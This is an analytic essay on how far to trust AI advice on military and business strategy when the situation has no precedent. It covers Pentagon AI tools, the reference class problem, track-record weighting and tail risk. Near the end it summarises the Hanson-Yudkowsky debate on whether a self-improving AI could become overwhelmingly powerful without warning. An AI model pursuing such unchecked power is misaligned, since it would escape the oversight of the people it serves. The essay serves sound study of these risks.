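# How far to trust AI advice on strategy when the situation has no precedent

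## AI advice, unprecedented situations and the reference class problem

Strategic advice recommends a course of action towards a large goal when other actors will respond and the outcome is hard to undo. Examples include advice on whether to blockade a port or whether a company should start a price war. For most of history people gave this advice, but governments, armed forces and companies now also ask AI systems for it. These are chiefly language models, such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which learn from large amounts of text to produce text.

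The usual way to decide how much weight a recommendation deserves is to check how the adviser's past recommendations or forecasts turned out, and what happened to others who faced the same choice. A hospital can do this with a program that reads X-rays by comparing thousands of readings with later diagnoses. A defence minister facing a confrontation between two navies of robot ships cannot, because there has never been one. A situation is unprecedented in this sense when no set of past cases is both similar enough and large enough to give a usable frequency. The AI's recommendation may be excellent, but the minister has little to check it against and perhaps an hour to decide.

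### What armed forces use AI advice for now

Most of the public information is American, and much of it concerns staff work such as drafting plans, supply schedules and briefing papers. In December 2025 the Pentagon unveiled GenAI.mil, an internal platform offering commercial language models to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and ChatGPT and Grok were added on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude is missing because its developer, Anthropic, insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused them. The platform is cleared for sensitive but unclassified material at most, and the Pentagon intends its version of ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration. *Stop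 Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the platform gained 1.5 million users in six months.

Some tools go further and help with planning itself. The Army Research Laboratory has built an experimental program called COA-GPT (COA is short for "course of action") for the Army's formal planning process, in which a staff works out several ways to carry out a mission and compares them. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes an experiment with it at Fort Irwin, California. The Air Force has run its own planning trial at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada.

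Targeting is a different activity, the choice of what to strike and in what order once a fight has begun. In June 2026 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". The department says Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own, so by its account the agents advise commanders, who make the decisions.

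People disagree about how much the commander decides at that pace. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. One reason for this concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement.

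The boldest official claim about wartime use of AI comes from a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued Elon Musk's company xAI over the gas turbines that power data centres for its model Grok. The government asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. As quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), Stanley said that Grok "enabled U.S. forces to deploy over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. Grok worked through the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting software.

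Two thousand targets in four days is about one every three minutes. The government offered this figure to persuade a judge that Grok's electricity supply was a matter of national security, so it had a strong reason to make Grok sound important. The figure also doesn't establish how many of the targets were the right ones, or which part of the work Grok did. Stanley's wording could cover ranking targets, matching weapons to them or summarising reports. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), a report for The Hill, quotes more of the declaration. In it, Stanley also credits Grok with support for planning workflows, report writing, logistics forecasts and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" (red-teaming means playing the enemy), so the same model serves both targeting and staff work.

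The least public information is available about AI's role in the resort to force, the decision whether to fight at all. A few political leaders make that decision, and senior commanders advise them on what the enemy can do and where each option would probably lead. Neither the Pentagon, in announcing Agent Network, nor Stanley, in published remarks, mentions any model's advice on whether to attack Iran. This is weak evidence either way, because a government that had taken such advice would be unlikely to announce it. A model could also shape the decision without any leader consulting it, if staff officers use it to draft the options that leaders consider. This is at least possible, since Stanley says three models are already suitable for "mission-critical operations" on secret and top-secret networks.

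### Why a war between AI-equipped powers has no precedent

No two major powers have fought each other while both relied on AI systems to propose targets, plans and responses. Russia and Ukraine both use AI in drones, so their war is perhaps the closest case so far, though not a close match. Preparations for a closer case are under way. The Pentagon plans to put its scattered drone efforts under a single four-star headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command, and wants it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

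The lack of past instances would matter less if there were good reason to expect such a war to work like earlier ones, but speed is one reason to doubt that it would. The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes Army leaders' goal for AI in command as "human decisions at machine speed". If both sides pursue that goal, each side's system will respond to moves the other's has only just proposed, and several rounds may pass before anyone senior has looked closely at the first. Each side will have tested its own system, but against a guess at the enemy's, so nobody will have tried the sequence of moves the two systems produce together.

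Stock markets offer a small civilian parallel. On May 6, 2010, trading programs that reacted to one another helped push American share prices down by several per cent and most of the way back up within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled the worst of the trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone.

An enemy can also study the adviser. The models on GenAI.mil are versions of products that anyone can buy, so an opponent can describe the crisis to a similar model, see what it recommends, and prepare for that. The opponent can also plant false reports where the American system is likely to pick them up. A forecaster who has been right about rain 80% of the time can expect to stay about that accurate, because the weather doesn't change in response to forecasts. But an AI adviser's good record against opponents who ignored it may stop applying once an opponent starts working against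 it, and a major power at war has the strongest motive to do so.

A historian could fairly object that every war is new in some respect and that people have learned from old ones anyway. Whether a situation counts as unprecedented depends on how it is described. This case has many precedents as a war between great powers, but none if the description adds that both sides take machine advice. The minister therefore faces an old problem in the philosophy of probability, the reference class problem.

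### The reference class problem

Many estimates of risk rest on a simple inference:

- A share *r* of Fs are G.
- This case is an F.
- So the chance that this case is G is *r*.

F is the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate a probability for the new case. The share *r* is the base rate, or how often the outcome G occurred in that class. If 4% of disputes between states end in war, and this is a dispute between states, then the chance that it ends in war is 4%. But this case is also a dispute at sea, a dispute between trading partners and a dispute in an election year. Each of those classes has its own *r*, so the same form of inference gives different probabilities for the same case.

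In the 1876 edition of *The Logic of Chance*, the English logician John Venn wrote that any single thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes of things". His example was the chance that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Figures for Englishmen of fifty give a different answer from figures for consumptives. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are long-run frequencies, named this the reference class problem. On his account, anyone who wants the probability of a single future event must first place it in a suitable class, and the probability will depend on the class chosen.

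Reichenbach also proposed using the narrowest reference class for which one can compile reliable statistics. If there are good figures for fifty-year-old Englishmen with tuberculosis, they override the figures for all fifty-year-old Englishmen, because they also account for the disease.

The rule requires a class that is both narrow and reliable, but a narrower class has fewer cases, which makes its estimate less reliable. With *n* independent cases and a true share *r*, the standard error of the estimate (roughly, how far it typically lands from the truth) is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). If *r* is 4%, 2,000 cases give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, while 20 cases give 4.4 points, which is larger than the share itself. As more details are added, the class shrinks until the present case is its only member. The base rate is then either 0 or 100%, and nobody can know which until the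 crisis is over.

In an unprecedented situation, the reference class is empty once it is restricted to cases that share the worrying feature, such as software on both sides proposing the next move. Under Reichenbach's rule, the analyst must then return to a wider class that ignores this feature. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap but neither contains the other. For example, a clash between the drones of two nuclear powers is both a nuclear crisis and a drone incident, and few or no past cases may belong to both classes.

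Several people have proposed ways to choose the right reference class. The philosopher James Franklin argues that it contains all the cases that share every relevant feature with the new one, where a feature is relevant if the outcome varies with it. The legal scholar Edward Cheng treats the choice as a statistical problem of model selection, in which each way of dividing cases into classes is scored on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. These methods work tolerably for valuing a house, because sales records show that the number of bathrooms affects the price and the owner's eye colour does not. They are little help with a feature that has never been present before, because nobody has data on how the outcome varies with it.

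*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* reaches a similar limit through machine learning. It argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A hospital with many thousands of patients can find those on whom two predictive models disagree and check which model's predictions come true. A head of government facing a single crisis cannot run that test.

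Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that every informative interpretation of probability has some version of the problem, so replacing Reichenbach's idea that probabilities are frequencies with another interpretation does not avoid it.

On the classical interpretation, a probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the total number of equally likely ones, so it depends on how the possibilities are divided up. The probability of war is one half if the possibilities are "war" and "no war", but a quarter if they are "war", "limited strikes", "stand-off" and "settlement". The logical interpretation makes probability the degree to which a body of evidence supports a hypothesis, so it depends on which evidence is included and the vocabulary used. The propensity interpretation makes probability the tendency of a physical set-up to produce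 an outcome. But that tendency depends on what kind of set-up it is, and "two fleets in a strait" may have a different tendency from "two fleets in a strait with jammed radios".

Hájek argues that even subjectivism, which looks like the best way out of the reference class problem, either gives no guidance or runs into the problem again. Subjectivism identifies a probability with someone's degree of belief, so it seems the minister can be 10% confident of war without choosing a class. But if the only requirement is that a person's beliefs obey the mathematics of probability, 10% and 90% are equally acceptable starting points, and it is unclear why anyone should act on either. Hájek calls accounts of this sort "no-theory" theories. If subjectivists add that beliefs should be constrained by observed frequencies, they must still say which class to take the frequencies from. *Reference Class Problem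 and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes the same objection to the philosopher Fuller, arguing that calling a probability a credence, or degree of belief, leaves open which objective considerations should constrain it.

Hájek himself suggests that probability is fundamentally conditional. On this view, the chance of war given that this is a naval dispute and the chance of war given that this is a nuclear crisis can differ without contradiction, and there is no single, unconditional chance of war. This removes the question of which number is the true one, but he concedes that a practical problem remains, because a person who has to act still needs to know which number to act on.

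The reference class problem also applies to a language model's answers. If a model's estimate of the chance of war is 2%, that figure is no more reliable than the comparison it is based on, and the user often cannot tell what that comparison was.

### Two uncrewed fleets

Suppose two nuclear-armed states each keep a fleet of uncrewed vessels in the same strait. Some of the vessels collide and then open fire. Several sink, but nobody dies. An AI adviser recommends sending a second fleet and estimates a 2% chance that the clash leads to war. An analyst tries to check that estimate against past cases. The case counts below are round numbers made up for illustration.

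| Reference class | Cases | Wars | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All militarised disputes between states | 2,000 | 80 | 4% | 3% to 5% |
| Crises between nuclear powers | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| Shoot-downs of drones | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| Clashes between two uncrewed fleets | 0 | 0 | none | 0% to 100% |

The interval in the last column is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the count. Suppose the government will accept a risk of war of up to 3% to keep the strait open. It should send the second fleet if it goes by the record of drone shoot-downs, but not if it goes by the record of militarised disputes or of nuclear crises.

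The class of militarised disputes is large because political scientists include any threat, display or use of force between states, from the seizure of a fishing boat to an invasion. Crises between nuclear powers match the present case in what is at stake, but there are so few that one coding decision can change the base rate. If the analyst relabels one of the two wars as a border clash, as someone might with the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, the rate drops from 10% to 5%.

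No one dies when a drone is shot down. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. His restraint is encouraging, but the incident involved only one aircraft, and a person had time to change his mind.

Corrections for small samples are of limited help. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of war as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of wars among *n* cases. For the drone shoot-downs this gives 1/52, or about 2%, which is more sensible than zero. The adviser gave the same figure, and anyone who accepts it may be accepting, without noticing, that drone incidents are the right comparison. For clashes between uncrewed fleets the rule gives 1/2, which comes entirely from the formula's starting assumption and not from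 any information about fleets.

All of these attempt the outside view, an estimate from the base rates of similar cases. The inside view instead reasons about the causes at work in the particular case. Here it raises several sensible points, but none of them provides a numerical estimate. With no dead sailors, the public puts less pressure on the government to retaliate, but commanders also have less reason to avoid shooting first. The software on each side may return fire within seconds, and neither government can be sure that the other ordered the attack.

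In practice the two views mix. Judging drone incidents to be "similar" depends on a belief about which causes matter, here that deaths drive escalation more than speed does. Two analysts who disagree about that will also disagree about the base rate, and more data on drone incidents will not resolve their disagreement. If they also disagree about which outcomes are possible, specialists call this deep uncertainty.

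### The adviser's own reference class

Judging an AI adviser by how often it is right requires choosing another reference class, the set of questions that count as similar to the current one. A minister who gives up on estimating the chance of war directly may still turn to the adviser's record, because the model has processed far more than any human staff could read.

An AI adviser's track record depends on which of its answers are included. Its answers to factual questions of every kind would form an enormous class, in which its accuracy would probably look high. It has made fewer forecasts of political events, and fewer still recommendations in simulated crises, which are artificial. It has made none in real clashes between AI-equipped fleets. The record also depends on which versions of the adviser it covers. Developers release new versions every few months, so last year's record is,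 strictly speaking, that of a different adviser.

Advice is also harder to score than a forecast. A forecast of war can be checked against events, but if a minister sends the fleet on an AI's recommendation, nobody observes what would have happened had it stayed in port. Even if war follows, sending the fleet may still have been the better of two bad options. Scoring the recommendation therefore requires a judgement about the alternative, which is the kind of judgement the minister wanted help with.

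The choice of class for the event and the choice of class for the adviser then compound each other. Let W stand for war and S for the adviser's assurance that the clash will stay limited. By Bayes' theorem,

P(W | S) / P(not W | S) = [P(W) / P(not W)] × [P(S | W) / P(S | not W)]

The first bracket is the odds of war before anyone consults the adviser, and it comes from the reference class for the event. The second comes from the adviser's record. Suppose one analyst starts from all militarised disputes, at 4%, and takes the record from everyday political questions, where the system gave its assurance in 20% of the cases that later escalated and in 90% of those that stayed calm (the figures are again illustrative). The chance of war given the assurance is then 0.9%. A second analyst starts from nuclear crises, at 10%, and takes the record from crisis simulations, where the figures are 60%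 and 80%. She gets 7.7%. Both analysts have applied the theorem correctly, but their answers differ by a factor of more than eight.

An AI system's good overall calibration does not settle whether to believe its forecast in a particular kind of situation. A forecaster is well calibrated over a set of questions if its stated confidence matches how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the events it calls 70% likely occur. This can hold for the whole set while failing badly for some of the questions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts at 70%, of which 950 concern routine matters and 50 concern crises. If 684 of the routine forecasts and 16 of the crisis forecasts come true, the total is 700 and the calibration at that level is perfect, even though only 32% of the crisis forecasts came true.

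Machine-learning systems learn from examples, and developers usually measure their accuracy on more examples of much the same kind. An input unlike the model's training data is out of distribution, and accuracy figures from ordinary tests may not apply to it. An unprecedented situation is not necessarily out of distribution. Robot navies have never fought each other, but there are many novels, war-game reports and staff-college essays about them, so a real clash could closely resemble a model's training text. Fluent, detailed advice about uncrewed fleets may then rest on a large literature of guesses. An event with many precedents can also be out of distribution if the developer's data happened to leave them out.

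Careful records of how military AI systems do on everyday questions would at least provide data for the wider reference classes, but even those records are some way off. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a Pentagon intelligence security official who is not directly involved in Agent Network welcomed the opportunities as many offices start to deploy agents, but acknowledged that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge.

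## The case for base rates and track records

A war between AI-equipped powers would be new, but history has many examples of wars, crises and hurried decisions by small groups. Defenders of base rates argue that a forecaster should start from these records and only then consider what is special about the case. They would likewise say that a decision-maker should trust an AI adviser only as far as its record on similar questions justifies, even if its explanation of why a blockade will work is persuasive.

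### The class before the story

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the argument in a 1979 paper on intuitive prediction. They found that people who forecast how a plan will turn out think about the plan itself and neglect the results of similar plans. They considered this perhaps the major source of error in forecasting. Their remedy is to start from the average of the class and move towards one's own guess only as far as the reliability of such guesses justifies:

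estimate = class average + *c* × (own guess − class average)

Here *c* is roughly the correlation between past guesses of this kind and the results. The forecaster should keep the new guess if *c* is 1, meaning past guesses tracked results perfectly, and give the class average if *c* is 0, meaning they showed no relation to results.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo, describes Kahneman's best-known example, which is his own failure. In 1976 he was working with a team on a curriculum in judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked each member to write down how much longer the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken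 seven to ten years. He rated the present team slightly below average. The expert had known this when he wrote his own estimate a few minutes earlier, yet it was as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

The formula turns a guess of 2 years into 7.2 years when the class average for the teams that finished is 8.5 years and *c* is set, for illustration, at 0.2.

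One story is weak evidence, and Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, calls the accuracy of the expert's figures "surely a fluke". His more general argument for the outside view is that planners can't foresee everything that will delay a project. Nobody could have listed in advance the divorces, illnesses and quarrels between offices that delayed this one. Other teams had run into unforeseen problems of their own, so their completion times already included the resulting delays. This is the best reason to use base rates in a new situation, where any list of what could go wrong is sure to be incomplete.

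Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist who has run large forecasting tournaments, gives much the same advice in *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner. He recommends finding a base rate first and then adjusting it for the details. People tend to stay close to the number they start with, so it helps to start with one that has some evidence behind it.

### How new are new projects?

Most of the evidence comes from construction and software. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg (2006) compared the forecast and actual costs of transport projects over 70 years. Rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. Rail lines also attracted about half the passengers planners expected. Errors caused by poor data should scatter around zero and shrink as methods improve. These errors did neither, so Flyvbjerg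 blames optimism and, where planners were competing for money, deliberate misrepresentation.

His alternative, reference class forecasting, has three steps. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is wide enough for statistics and narrow enough for comparison, works out the distribution of their results, and then places the new project in that distribution. In 2004 engineers applied the method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh, which the planners expected to cost £320 million, including a reserve. Based on past projects, the engineers concluded that the city should budget £400 million to have an 80% chance of staying within its limit. This adjustment was in the right direction but far too small, as the line that opened in 2014, which differed somewhat from the plan, cost about £628 million in 2004 prices.

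It takes a direct comparison, not just bad forecasts by the usual method, to show that the outside view is better. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two such comparisons. For private-equity investments, a reference class did better than a few analogies the decision-maker happened to know. For film revenues, a method that combined a reference class with judgements of similarity did better than regression models. Both fields have many past cases to draw on.

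Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024), in *Uniqueness Bias*, suspected that very few projects have no precedent. They asked the leaders of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and therefore hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points larger. They estimated that the chance of an extreme overrun (76% or more) was 1% for a project rated 1 and 37% for a project rated 10. One of the projects rated 10 was the installation in the Czech Republic of a standard warehouse program that the same company had already installed in nearly 1,000 other places.

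In *The Uniqueness Trap*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues then looked for precedents for the 59 projects rated 7 or higher, and found one for every project. This is striking, though the researchers themselves decided what counted as similar. The link with overruns is weaker evidence, because the interviews took place after the projects had ended. A manager who has overspent has a motive to call the project unique, and the researchers concede they cannot rule this out.

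All 59 projects were new to the people running them but familiar elsewhere. A clash between two AI-advised fleets would be new to everyone, and the evidence from IT has little bearing on such cases. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that choosing a reference class becomes harder when the technology is unfamiliar. In their debate about the future of AI, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how well base rates hold after a real break with the past.

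The project researchers' best answer for a truly new case comes from Sweden. In 2004 a Swedish official needed to know how much the nuclear industry should pay towards dismantling its reactors, and no country had yet carried out such a programme. Flyvbjerg told him he had no data and could not help. The official pointed out that Flyvbjerg did have data on roads, bridges, tunnels and railways. Dismantling reactors would take longer, and engineers had far less experience of it, so its cost risk should be at least as high. Sweden used the transport figures as a minimum and planned to revise them later.

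A government could treat an AI adviser in the same way. If the system is wrong on 10% of ordinary political questions, the government can plan for a higher error rate in a war between AI-equipped powers. It only needs to be confident that the war is harder to predict. But the method gives no upper limit, so the error rate could be 15% or 60%.

### Discounting the record

To estimate an adviser's accuracy on a new question from its track record, someone has to decide how much the old questions resemble the new one. Suppose an adviser has answered 90 of 100 questions correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimated accuracy of (90 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 0.89. The rule assumes that the next question is of the same kind as the previous hundred.

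Medical statisticians face a similar difficulty when a disease is so rare that a trial cannot recruit enough patients, and they want to use results from an earlier trial that was not quite the same. One of their tools is the power prior, which Bennett, White and colleagues (2021) explain in *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data*. It counts each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the true accuracy is *p*, the probability of a record with *x* right and *y* wrong answers is proportional to *p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^*y*. Raising that expression to a power *w* between 0 and 1 has the same effect as having seen only *wx* right answers and *wy* wrong ones. With a uniform prior, the estimate becomes

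(*wx* + 1) / (*w*(*x* + *y*) + 2)

If each past question counts as 0.05 of a relevant one, the adviser has in effect answered five relevant questions and got 4.5 right. The estimate is then (4.5 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 0.79.

| Weight of each past case | Equivalent relevant cases | Estimated accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.13 to 0.98 |
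| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |

Every row uses the same hundred answers from the adviser. Changing only the judgement of similarity lowers the adviser's estimated reliability from high to no better than a coin toss. The interval widens even faster than the estimate falls, and at a weight of 0.05 the data are compatible with an adviser that is wrong more often than right.

The 0.5 in the last row comes from the prior and suits questions with two possible answers. If the adviser must pick the best of five courses of action, a blind guess is right a fifth of the time. Using a prior with that average, Beta(1, 4), lowers the estimate at a weight of 0.01 from 0.63 to 0.32.

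Giving the whole record a single weight is also crude. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) weight each past case by how closely it resembles the present one, then divide the weighted successes by the total weight. Suppose the adviser got 76 of 80 everyday questions right but only 14 of 20 questions about crises, for an unweighted frequency of 0.90. If each everyday question has a weight of 0.01 and each crisis question 0.2, the weighted frequency is 3.56/4.8, or 0.74, and adding the uniform prior lowers it to 0.67. It therefore matters a good deal to score crisis questions separately, even when there are only 20.

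Billot and colleagues prove that anyone whose probabilities obey a few plausible rules must be using some set of similarity weights, but they add that the proof does not show how to choose them. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, propose estimating the weights by finding those that best explain the outcomes already on record. This works for a patient considering an operation, because the records show how much age or blood pressure changes the result, but Gilboa and his coauthors do not think it works for wars. One patient's operation seldom affects another's, whereas governments learn from the last war and change their behaviour in the next, so each new war also changes what the forecaster is trying to measure.

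Asking experts for the weight is hardly easier. Whitehead, Wason and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian sample size determination using robust commensurate priors with interpretable discrepancy weights* that the number of patients a trial needs often responds very unevenly to such discounts, which makes it hard to get sensible values from specialists. One way around this is a tipping-point analysis, which *Evaluating treatments in rare indications warrants a Bayesian approach* describes for medical data. The analyst varies the weight to find the value at which the decision changes. If a minister will act on the advice only when its estimated accuracy is at least 0.8, the tipping point for the record of 90 out of 100 is a weight of 0.06. An official who thinks a past question is worth a tenth of a relevant one should follow the advice, and a colleague who thinks it is worth a twentieth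 should not. Neither has data to convince the other, but both can see that they disagree about the weight.

The discount has two further weaknesses. A developer can overwhelm it with volume, since 10,000 everyday questions at a weight of 0.01 count as much as 100 fully relevant ones and bring the estimate back to 0.89. Bennett and colleagues suggest adjusting the weight when an old data set is much larger than the new one, and capping the total weight of the everyday questions would also work here. Weighted averages also ignore trends. Suppose the adviser scores 90% on routine questions, 80% on slightly unusual ones, 70% on odd ones and 60% on very odd ones. A sensible person would expect about 50% on even odder questions, but no weighted average of those four scores can fall below 60%.

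### Choosing the class to suit the conclusion

If the choice of reference class determines the answer, people will choose the class that gives the answer they want. A minister who wants to send the second fleet into the strait can cite drone shoot-downs, and an opponent can cite nuclear crises. Forecasters call this reference class tennis.

The usual reply is to fix several reference classes in advance and average them. The essay *Model Combination and Adjustment* takes this approach to the debate between inside and outside views, borrowing from statistics and machine learning, where combining models is routine. In the illustrative figures for the strait, war followed 4% of militarised disputes, 10% of nuclear crises and 0% of drone shoot-downs. The average is 4.7%, so the government, which will accept at most 3%, should keep the fleet in port. But if its staff add two more classes in which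 no war followed, such as balloon incursions and collisions between fishing boats, the average falls to 2.8% and the fleet sails. The decision still depends on which classes the staff include.

This is why the list has to be written before the crisis, when nobody knows which answer it will favour. Drug regulation offers a model. The FDA, the American drug regulator, recommends that companies using outside data in a Bayesian trial settle and submit the details before the trial begins. *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the guidance also calls for companies to identify all the relevant data, including unfavourable studies. A defence ministry could do the same with an AI adviser by writing down beforehand which of its past answers will count and how much. That would stop most of the cheating, but the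 weights could still be wrong, and a crisis may depend on some feature that nobody thought to list.

### Options that nobody tried

Suppose an adviser has recommended a show of force in 30 crises and correctly predicted each time that the other side would back down. That record doesn't show whether quiet talks would have achieved the same result with less risk or expense.

*When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper in *Strategy Science*, works out what happens in a market where every firm leaves its strategy to an AI agent. Each agent has a catalogue of possibly billions of business models and a library of theories about the results each would bring. In every period, the agent recommends the business model with the best forecast over a limited horizon, the firm adopts it, and the agent uses the results to revise its confidence in the theories. It never learns what the other business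 models would have earned. The assumptions otherwise favour the agents, since they update without error and at least one theory in each library correctly describes the results that the agent will observe.

The paper proves that such a market settles into an approximate self-confirming equilibrium. Each agent then makes the best choice according to its own forecasts, which are almost perfect for everything it observes. Its forecasts for the untried business models can still be badly wrong, because nothing ever corrects them. For example, an agent might expect model A to earn 10 million a year and model B to earn 8 million. It chooses A, which earns 10 million as forecast, so it sees no reason to try B, which would have earned 15 million.

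The result still holds when the market produces kinds of outcome the agents had not listed. A manager can restart the search by adding a new business model to the catalogue, but has little incentive to do so while profits are good. An adviser can therefore stay well calibrated for years while recommending the second-best course, and people will be less willing to intervene as its forecasts look better.

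Defenders of base rates can answer that the reference class should include everyone who faced the choice, not only the adviser's own clients. Other governments have tried quiet talks, and their results are on record. This helps, although governments may choose talks mainly in milder crises, which would make talks look more effective than they are. A government can also try the neglected option in small disputes, where a mistake does less harm. The paper also cites earlier research in which human managers, learning only from what they had tried, fell into the same trap. That is a fair defence of AI advice when the alternative is a human adviser with the same narrow experience, but it adds no information about the untried option.

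### Disasters that have not happened yet

An adviser's accuracy rate counts every error equally, whatever the damage. If 99 recommendations each gain a country 1 unit of whatever it values and the hundredth loses it 1,000, the adviser is right 99% of the time, but the country loses an average of about 9 units per recommendation. The track record also may not reveal the risk of a catastrophe. An adviser whose recommendations lead to catastrophe once in 200 times has a 61% chance of getting through its first 100 without one.

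Averages are least informative where a few extreme events cause most of the damage, as in wars. *Regression to the Tail* (2020) found this pattern in the cost overruns of the Olympic Games, and concludes that an overrun larger than any so far will eventually happen. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), which examines pandemics over 2,500 years, argues that in such data most of the information lies in the extremes and the frequent small events are almost noise. A hundred sound AI recommendations about minor disputes would then be very weak evidence that its advice will be sound in the dispute that matters most.

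A wide reference class often contains the disasters that a short record lacks. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. NASA's managers put the chance of a fatal failure at about 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman disputed that figure in the official inquiry, citing a safety officer's count of almost 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Even allowing for NASA's extra care with crewed flights, Feynman thought 1 in 100 more reasonable. The shuttle programme eventually lost two of its 135 missions, so the record of earlier rockets was a far better guide than either the shuttle's clean record or the managers' estimate.

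Under the same approach, the minister would set aside an AI adviser's unbroken run of success and ask how often confident advice to escalate has ended in disaster, whoever gave it. There are enough such cases in history to justify caution, but they cannot show the rate of failures that could occur only when both sides use machines. Flyvbjerg also concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent. The adviser's own record will not establish a failure rate soon, because showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 leads to catastrophe takes about 3,000 relevant recommendations without one. If each past case provides only a hundredth as much evidence as a relevant one, it takes 300,000 past cases.

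## The case for reasoning from causes

A minister who would need 300,000 past cases to measure an AI adviser's failure rate has to judge its advice some other way. One option is to work out how the thing in question operates and judge a recommendation by the argument for it rather than by the adviser's record. An engineer can tell that a new design of bridge won't carry a train, even though nobody has built one like it, because she knows how steel behaves under load and can add up the forces.

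The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defended reasoning from causes in a 2008 online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In one of his examples, someone can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed other people who drank it. A chemist who had never heard of a poisoning could make the same prediction by knowing that a substance in hemlock disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles. The chemist still relies on experience, but of molecules rather than poisonings. Yudkowsky argued that causal models can handle a new thing if it consists of "sufficiently similar parts put together in a new structure". Weather models built on the laws of physics rely on the same idea.

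Many parts of a fight between two robot fleets are familiar in this way. Suppose an adviser writes that the enemy's vessels return fire within four seconds, and that an order to stop takes ninety seconds to reach them. The shooting can then go on for a minute and a half after both governments want it to end. The minister's staff can test both figures without having seen such a battle.

### Growth transitions and the origin of life

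Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it went from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

Hanson's reference class was the few times growth sped up sharply. By his figures, animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years. The industrial economy doubled in 58 years at first and now takes about 15. If the pattern continued, the economy would next double every week or two. But in the two latest transitions, farming and industry, no small group ended up far ahead of everyone else. Hanson attributed this mainly to leaking know-how, and expected the same with AI. He also pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools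 that would help it build better tools. The team produced the mouse and an early form of hypertext, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

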